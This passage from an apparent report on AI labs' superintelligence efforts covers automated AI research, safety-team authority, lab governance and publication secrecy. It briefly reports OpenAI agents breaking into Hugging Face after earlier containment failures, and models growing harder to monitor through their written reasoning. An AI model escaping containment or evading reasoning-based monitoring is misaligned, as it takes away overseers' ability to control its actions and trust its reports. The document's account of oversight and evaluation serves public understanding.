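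SSI's scientific approach also differs from Meta's. 余 (2026) explained in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that Sutskever sees diminishing returns from making today's language models larger. He thinks their main weakness is that they generalise badly, doing superbly at one task but failing when the setting changes. He wants a different way of learning, closer to how the brain works. If he is right, a small group with time to think may do better than a large one that has to release a new model every few months.

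SSI is small but still needs a great deal of computing power. It said Nvidia's investment would let it increase its computing supply tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The companies did not disclose the amount, which several news outlets put at $5 billion. Nvidia said it invested after getting close access to SSI's highly confidential research. SSI's secrecy is therefore selective, since a supplier and investor has seen work that other scientists have not.

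The secrecy also makes SSI the hardest of these companies to judge. Nvidia's investment is evidence that a well-informed company was impressed, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, because SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips. Staff turnover looks modest, although Daniel Gross, one of the three founders, left in June 2025 and joined Meta's new division the next month. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) raised the possibility that the company would soon show a product. That would test Sutskever's ideas in public, but it would also depart somewhat from his plan to go straight to superintelligence.

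### Microsoft's limits

Microsoft started late because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own. The two companies removed that restriction in October 2025, and Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team a few days later. He described systems that would work on particular human problems, with medical diagnosis as an early target. He argued against building an AI with unlimited autonomy and rejected the idea of a race to AGI.

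These limits should affect the first decision, which is what to build. A diagnostic system doesn't need freedom to pursue its own goals, and researchers can test it against doctors. But Suleyman's post set out principles without a measurable limit on ability or autonomy, so outsiders would struggle to tell if Microsoft had broken them. A medical system that outperforms every doctor may also need much the same general reasoning as an unrestricted system.

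Microsoft can take its time developing its own models because it can keep using OpenAI's in its products. MAI-1-preview, a large language model that Microsoft trained in-house and presented in August 2025, started outside the top ten in a public ranking of chatbots. In March 2026 Microsoft put another executive in charge of its Copilot assistant so that Suleyman could concentrate on models and superintelligence. This separated research from products while Meta was bringing them closer together. It is hard to tell from one reorganisation whether the "humanist" limits have changed what the researchers do.

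### OpenAI's plan to automate research

OpenAI wants AI to take over a growing part of the research process. In a livestream in October 2025, Altman thought it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme. Chen (2026) recalled the two target dates in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, when the first one came due.

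On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't state how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had earlier spoken of interns that "can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", according to Transformer. Acceleration is harder to show than the ability to complete tasks, and OpenAI claims only that its findings are consistent with its staff's impression of faster progress.

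The later figures OpenAI published on 18 November give a better idea of what the intern can do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarised them. They cover agents, AI systems that carry out jobs in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, so the models didn't necessarily improve that much.

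An assistant that fails at most day-long tasks can still be useful if a researcher can run several copies at once and discard the failures. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents working together. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Some researchers complained to OpenAI's interviewers about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement.

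Measures of how long OpenAI's agents run look more impressive than other measures of their work, but are less informative. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day of human labour. By October, the figure had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the August figure as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI was counting running time, much of which may have produced nothing of value.

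Using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code made up the largest share of the work in January 2026, and help with technical problems and the monitoring of training runs have grown noticeably since. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems after attendance declined. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. People still set the priorities and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system.

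The second target, for March 2028, depends mostly on that remaining part. Kahn describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. There are early signs of progress toward such a system. When OpenAI asked staff about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, staff credited the ideas to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the main phase of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

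OpenAI's organisation seems to suit this plan, because Codex is both a product and a research tool. Customers pay for its development, and the company's researchers find its faults. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that nearly everyone at the company uses Codex. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly amount of text that the median researcher generated with Codex and ChatGPT rose more than 50-fold, compared with 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role. Some of the paper's writers work for OpenAI and others worked for it as contractors, but no outsider could have collected these data.

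### Why a model may be worth most inside the company

A company that expects AI to speed up AI research can benefit from a new model before releasing it, by using it to build the next one, whereas an ordinary software company makes money from a product only after release. Transformer adds that labs are short of talented people, and that even the best researchers have to sleep. Thousands of copies of an automated researcher could work through the night, if there were enough chips to run them.

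The evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI development is strongest for Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, according to The Rundown AI. However, METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The gain may also be smaller for research with vaguer goals.

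If the estimate is right and applies to research in general, a lab that kept up this pace would do in six months what used to take it more than eleven. It would need only a little over two months to gain the two-month lead that Zuckerberg values so highly, provided its rival still worked at the old speed. But rivals have agents too, and can improve them by buying access to a better model. A company therefore has a reason to delay selling its best model, since selling it to competitors would also help their research.

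At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The October rate would come to about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. Chips that run these agents also can't serve customers. OpenAI's staff seem to think the agents are worth it. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

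Even when agents design experiments quickly, the company still needs chips to run them, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time. Its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents were not the only cause. If chips become the main constraint, automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for them. A company with a few very good ideas, which is roughly what SSI hopes to be, would then lose less by having few people.

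### Objections from inside

Critics outside the labs have objected to the whole project. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought an obscene expression of disbelief was the right response to some of the world's richest companies trying to fully automate AI research. Some of the people doing the research also have doubts.

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at FAIR, published *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* in December 2025, a few weeks after LeCun left. They describe self-improvement as a series of steps. Models already adjust their own weights in training, generate some of their own training data and grade their own answers. Next they would redesign their own structure and code, and finally produce better successors without people. Weston and Foerster call this goal misguided and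 propose "co-improvement" instead. Companies would build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, and people would become more capable along with the machines.

Weston and Foerster argue that research would go faster if people and AI collaborated, because they are currently good at different things. The large advances of the past needed new data and new methods together, and researchers found them only after many dead ends, so anything that makes researchers better should bring the next advance sooner. They argue that collaboration would also be safer, because people could correct the direction at each step, whereas an autonomous system told to "solve AI" might do so without taking human needs into account. They answer the objection that labs already work this way by saying that today's models help with research mostly as a by-product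 of their general ability. Models became good at coding when companies trained them for it, and Weston and Foerster want the same effort for collaboration, with its own tests and training data.

The paper states a position and reports no experiments. Its argument about speed holds only while people have something to add, and its authors expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. They also expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to lead to a superintelligence that can improve itself. They disagree with OpenAI mainly about how to reach superintelligence and who should become more capable on the way.

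OpenAI's current practice looks much like co-improvement. People choose the problems, and in the six months before its September report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But OpenAI treats success without intervention as a sign of progress, whereas Weston and Foerster would want to measure how much better the person and the machine do together. Because companies usually improve what they measure, scoring agents on how rarely they need help will probably produce agents that leave people out.

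Weston and Foerster also regret that some industrial labs are turning away from open research, and they warn against citing the risk of misuse as an excuse when the real motive is competition. FAIR still allowed them to publish this. There is little sign that their criticism changed Meta's plans, since in an August 2026 essay Zuckerberg still reserved enough computing power for self-improvement to keep up with rivals.

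Wang, who runs Meta's main training team, has since voiced a similar fear. In November 2026 he warned that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He doubted that humans could control superintelligence or AI that improves itself without any constraint. Wang has far more power over Meta's research than Weston and Foerster do, so it will be easier to tell whether he acts on his worry.

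In his essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, because the answer to powerful AI becomes more powerful AI. Pachocki's two positions could be consistent if OpenAI had a reliable way to tell when a model was safe enough to work on defences. But he reports that one of the main checks is becoming less dependable, namely reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. On the day his essay appeared, OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards its automated researcher and kept the date of March 2028.

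## Where safety teams sit and how much authority they have

The voluntary slowdowns that Pachocki hopes for can happen only if someone inside a company recognises a danger and someone with authority acts on it. These are usually different people. Most staff with "safety" in their job titles can find problems and propose fixes, but they can't hold back a model.

### Four jobs

Safety work at an AI company divides into four jobs. The first is alignment research. The second is testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The third is building safeguards, including filters on user requests and monitoring of what a model does. The fourth is deciding whether to go ahead with training, internal use or release. OpenAI divided these jobs roughly as follows after a reorganisation in July 2026.

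| Job | Who does it at OpenAI | Whom they answer to | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Alignment researchers | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | No |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Saachi Jain, head of safety, under Glaese | No, but their results can trigger a review |
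| Building safeguards | Safety systems staff | Jain, under Glaese | No |
| Deciding whether to proceed | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | Yes |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. But under OpenAI's safety framework, the company's leaders make the final decision and can accept a risk against the group's advice.

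A safety team's power over releases also protects people less than it once did, because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. An alignment researcher who sees a problem during training therefore needs influence months before anyone discusses a release.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to do the first of these jobs for systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team and gave themselves four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use a great deal of computing power to run it on the problem of aligning the smarter systems. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

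The pledge was for a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's supply grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 supply would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say publicly how it would spread the amount over the four years, so it could have supplied very little in the first year without breaking the pledge.

The team lasted ten months. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and the team disbanded, and that OpenAI said it was redistributing the work across the company. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got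 close to 20%.

Altman and Brockman replied in a joint post, which a forum user reposted under the title *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. They promised rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and said they were willing to delay a release until the model met their safety bar. They gave no figures for the team's computing power, so outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI meant to supply most of it later. But OpenAI disbanded the team with more than three years of the promise left, so a plan to supply it later would have been of little use to the team.

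OpenAI created this team because it expected superintelligence, so pursuing superintelligence can lead to safety research as well as crowd it out. Leike blamed commercial priorities for what followed, writing that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". But a company racing to superintelligence might have made the same choice, because it would have needed the same chips for its next model.

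By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left over a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Leike and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to Anthropic. Fortune also reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until that September, had often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. Safety researchers could therefore take a dispute to an executive, but an executive who settles disputes personally can decide each one differently.

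### Two closures, a merger and a disputed closure

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. Miles Brundage, who led it, had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. When he left, he wrote that OpenAI, the other leading labs and the world were all unready, and that it had become hard to publish on everything he thought important while he worked at OpenAI.

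A month earlier OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to keep AGI development true to the company's mission of benefiting humanity. Tech Brew (2026), citing Platformer, reported that OpenAI dissolved the seven-person team in February 2026. Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up" and took the title of chief futurist. Neither team had the power to hold back a model, so OpenAI lost only their advice when it closed them. That loss may still be important, because staff busy testing the next model have little time to ask whether the company should be building it.

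In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety teams, which do the testing. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Glaese, whose role combining research and safety was new. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Jain took over as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The merger can't have been a response to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the press reported the merger before OpenAI realised its agents had done so.

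A dispute followed in August over whether OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that had tested its models for catastrophic risks since 2023. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) repeated this in *OpenAI preparedness team*, published by The Next Web on 17 August, without first asking OpenAI for comment, and added the company's response the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated the article.

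Nobody disputes that the work is now spread among leaders in different subjects. The dispute is over whether those people still form a team, which is partly a question of definition. The difference would matter in practice if nobody looked at all the results together, because a model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself may be more dangerous than either test suggests. By OpenAI's account, Jain is in a position to notice this, but Constantin's original article concluded that no single team had an overall view any longer.

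According to the same article, OpenAI said it was streamlining before a stock-market listing. If that is right, ordinary corporate reorganization explains the change better than the pursuit of superintelligence does.

### Inside research or apart from it

The main reason to put safety staff inside research is that many problems begin in training. Tomek Korbak, for example, worked at OpenAI on why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A reviewer who sees only the finished model might notice that its reasoning is less informative, but could do little except ask for another training run. A researcher who works with the model's designers can object while the design is still easy to change, and has access to code and chips that an outsider would have to request. Altman and Brockman made a similar argument in 2024 when they called for "a very tight feedback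 loop".

The case for separating safety teams from the research organisation is that a safety researcher inside it who disagrees with its leaders still depends on them for promotion and computing power. Those leaders want to finish the next model. Even if nobody is cynical, everyone involved would prefer to interpret an ambiguous test result in the way that lets the work continue. For much the same reason, banking regulators expect banks to give risk managers independence from traders and direct access to the board.

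Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which a technology company sets up a team to deal with the harm its products may do, then gradually loses interest and cuts the team's funding. When staff complain publicly, the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says its work is everyone's responsibility. According to the column, versions of this happened at Meta and Google before OpenAI. The pattern fits the end of Superalignment quite well but the 2026 changes less well, since OpenAI kept named leaders for each kind of dangerous ability and nobody seems to have lost a job when it spread out the Preparedness work.

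A separate safety team can still lack authority. Superalignment had its own name, prominent leaders and a public promise of resources, but it still had to ask for chips from a company that also wanted them for products. A team can refuse effectively only if its opponents can't cut its budget and a decision-maker has to hear it. The two approaches can also be combined, since the four jobs have different needs. Alignment research and safeguards probably gain most from being close to the people who train models, while testing and the final decision gain more from independence. OpenAI's merger put testing under the same vice president as research, which leaves the power to refuse with the company's executives and the board above them.

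### Who can overrule the executives

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit's board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, including Helen Toner, then left the board. They had the legal power to remove him but could not make the decision hold against the wishes of the staff and investors, many of whom stood to lose a great deal of money if the company fell apart.

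In May 2024, less than two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman would lead the committee, which meant the chief executive would help oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

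In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and stopped capping returns. These changes made OpenAI easier to invest in, so the need for money explains them well, although OpenAI needed so much money partly because of what it was trying to build. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after securing 20 concessions.

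Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, examined how OpenAI had kept to those terms. The nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors. In decisions about safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety committee now belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards or halt a release. The corporation also had to adopt the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival is still formally in place.

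The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He reported no pushback. This is good evidence that the committee's authority is real, but outsiders can't tell how much risk the delays removed, because OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee asked for them.

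Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can oversee a company of OpenAI's size. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint another such director, and had not done so when the campaign published its report in September. The two directors it added in July sit on both boards and run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. OpenAI has also not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The campaign could not establish whether, before the Hugging Face incident, anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures.

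A part-time committee can act only on what it knows, and it learns much of that from staff whose managers want to release the model. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. That description leaves out the oversight the attorneys general had insisted on.

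Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. It could change the company's direction over several years, but it can't veto a model and is poorly suited to stopping an imminent release. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions about dangerous abilities and safeguards. The officer appointed that month, Jared Kaplan, was also the chief science officer and helped to lead the company's research.

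Google DeepMind has no independent owner or board of its own. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products, and its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from very capable systems. Both councils are part of a business that Google's chief executive ultimately controls. DeepMind's founders had wanted more independence, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about a separate legal structure.

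Under the safety framework Meta published in 2025, a leadership team decides whether to release a model. Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so no committee of Meta's board could oppose him for long. Meta's Oversight Board rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no power over model releases. In 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, which brought safety staff closer to product work. This happened long before Meta declared superintelligence its aim, so the reasons probably had little to do with that aim.

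### The dismissals of October 2026

Boards and outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to tell them about problems. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe.

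OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed had mishandled sensitive information by not following its procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear policy violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not publicly described what each person did, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. After the three published a letter on 8 October, OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

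Korbak reported that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that senior leaders knew of this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

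Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and she says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information about Astra to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported on 1 September that a new technique in Astra was raising security concerns. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit models whose reasoning people can't monitor.

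Much depends on whether the rules were clear at the time, and OpenAI says they were. The researchers say staff were still developing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a written rule while doing what colleagues have long treated as normal. A company that gives outsiders access to unreleased models has good reason to protect its secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss former employees. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's account because it hasn't disclosed the details, and the researchers are defending their reputations.

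In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in 2024 after he sent the board a memo about weak security and shared a document on safety with outside researchers. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* quotes his claim that sharing such documents was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time". He also said the company told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his firing.

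Whatever the real reasons, the dismissals can discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. If employees don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal, the easiest way to protect their own jobs is to say less. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess. They sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, so the directors heard directly from people who no longer had to please a manager.

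On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Ten days later the company published principles for their work, in which it asked for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot programme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Safety researchers told reporters that this fell far short of the pledge (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

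*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, which show how the new rules treat conversations with staff. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

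These terms give staff some of the clarity the three researchers asked for and protect the public from one employee's mistake or grudge. They also give the company considerable control over whether an employee's warning becomes public. The rule matters most for facts that leave little trace in the data, such as a manager's decision to ignore a test result, because an evaluator may have only the employee's word for them.

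## What companies publish about their research and models

OpenAI's terms for Apollo limit what an outside evaluator may report about the company. OpenAI's own researchers usually have less freedom, because employees of AI companies generally can't publish a paper without their employer's approval. Companies also choose which facts about a model to include in the documents released with it. These choices determine most of what outsiders can learn about how a frontier model works and how its maker tested it.

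### How a paper gets through review

Publication review is a company's internal process for deciding whether, when and in what form to publish a research paper. Companies rarely describe their procedures, but in an industrial laboratory the authors usually show a draft to their manager and to colleagues who can judge the science. Lawyers look for inventions worth patenting and for admissions that might help someone suing the company. Communications staff consider how journalists will read the paper. If it concerns the company's main model, a senior person from that team may also have to agree.

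Reviewers may approve the paper, ask for cuts, delay it or refuse it. Cuts often remove details that other scientists would need to repeat the work, such as the model's size or the source of the data. The authors can rewrite, argue or wait. If they resign, they can publish new work elsewhere, but confidentiality agreements usually still cover their earlier work, including the blocked paper.

The fullest public account of how a company vets research before publication concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises the scientists' accounts, managers held some papers for up to six months and blocked others, particularly papers that revealed sensitive information about Gemini models or compared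 them unfavourably with competitors. They also stopped some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile.

Keeping Gemini's methods from rivals has a commercial purpose, and in the 2013 race model it might also reduce the danger. Six months is three times the two-month lead that Zuckerberg called incredibly valuable. Suppressing an unflattering comparison, however, protects only Google's reputation. Deciding when to publish weaknesses in another company's system is harder, because immediate publication could help attackers. Computer-security researchers commonly warn the maker privately, then publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, even if the maker objects.

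DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. One anonymous scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer". In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that builds AI for science, doubted that DeepMind would now release something as important as AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may be a poor example, because the six-month delay applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

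By August 2026 the rules had become part of an argument about why researchers were leaving. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff. In spring 2023 DeepMind gained about twelve researchers and engineers for each one it lost, but by the third quarter of 2026 only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules. The DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan instead blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they list on the stock market. Of those who left in the latest year, 39% went to one of those two companies, which guard the details of their main models about as closely as Google does, so freedom to publish was probably not the main attraction for them.

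### What companies have held back

OpenAI had broken more sharply with open publication two years before the DeepMind reports. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, described the model's abilities, limitations and safety testing at length. But *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that the report left out the model's architecture and number of weights, the hardware and computing power behind it, and how OpenAI assembled the data and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told an interviewer at the time that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to become more important.

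OpenAI's Charter had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead the company to publish less, but when the reduction came, ChatGPT was a few months old and several large companies wanted to copy it. Such omissions are now normal for OpenAI, and it withholds even more than it did then. In 2024 it disclosed that it had trained its flagship model on Microsoft's cloud computers, but in 2025 it would not name the supplier for that model's successor.

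At Meta, the change came later. The Information reported in autumn 2025 that FAIR's researchers had to put their papers through additional review, which some saw as restricting a freedom they had always had. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing work that could help competitors. Yann LeCun was so bothered that he talked in September of stepping down as FAIR's chief scientist. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, he was also upset that Meta had made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its superintelligence division.

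Of the documented cases, this one has the closest link to superintelligence, because the extra review began within months of Meta's reorganisation to pursue it. FAIR's new role seems to explain the link. Once Wang decided to use FAIR's ideas in Meta's largest training runs, a paper about one of those ideas could reveal part of how the next model was made. A company reorganising its laboratory just to sell better chatbots would have had the same problem. FAIR researchers could still publish critical work under the extra review, as Weston and Foerster did in December 2025 with their criticism of self-improving AI.

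The dispute over OpenAI's economic research is different because reading that research would not help a competitor train a better model. In late 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two members of the economic research team left, partly for this reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that one of them, Tom Cunningham, described in his farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. The company said it had only expanded the team's scope, according to an excerpt from WIRED's report in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

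The team was still presenting work on jobs in April 2026, when one of its labour economists spoke at the event recorded in OpenAI's *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026). The talk shows that OpenAI has not abandoned the subject, but it can't settle the dispute, because outsiders see only the studies that passed review. If a company runs ten sound studies, five of which find job losses, and publishes only one of those five along with the five that don't, every published number may be correct while the overall picture is badly wrong.

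A similar dispute had occurred among OpenAI's leaders. Before the board dismissed Altman in 2023, he reproached Helen Toner, then a director, over a paper she had co-written that criticised OpenAI. Fortune recalled the episode when Brundage complained of limits on what he could publish. These disputes are about reputation. The risk of misuse can't explain them, and the pursuit of superintelligence probably doesn't either.

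Anthropic has given the most explicit safety argument for holding back research. In a 2023 statement of its views, it said that it generally didn't publish work on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up that progress. It does publish a good deal on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. This is close to the policy Bostrom recommended. Anthropic can also have commercial reasons for withholding information, and it gave one when asked directly. In a 2025 study of what AI companies disclose, it answered 27 of the academics' 100 questions by saying that it withheld the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property".

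Asking every company for the same specific facts would show more clearly which ones have become more secretive than counting each company's papers by year would. A company's count could rise every year because it published more safety research, even while it held back the few papers that explain its main model.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which scores each company on 100 questions about its flagship model, with one point for each adequate answer. Thirty-four questions cover the data, labour and computing power that went into the model; 30 cover the model itself, its testing and its release;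 and 36 cover how people use it and how the company deals with misuse.

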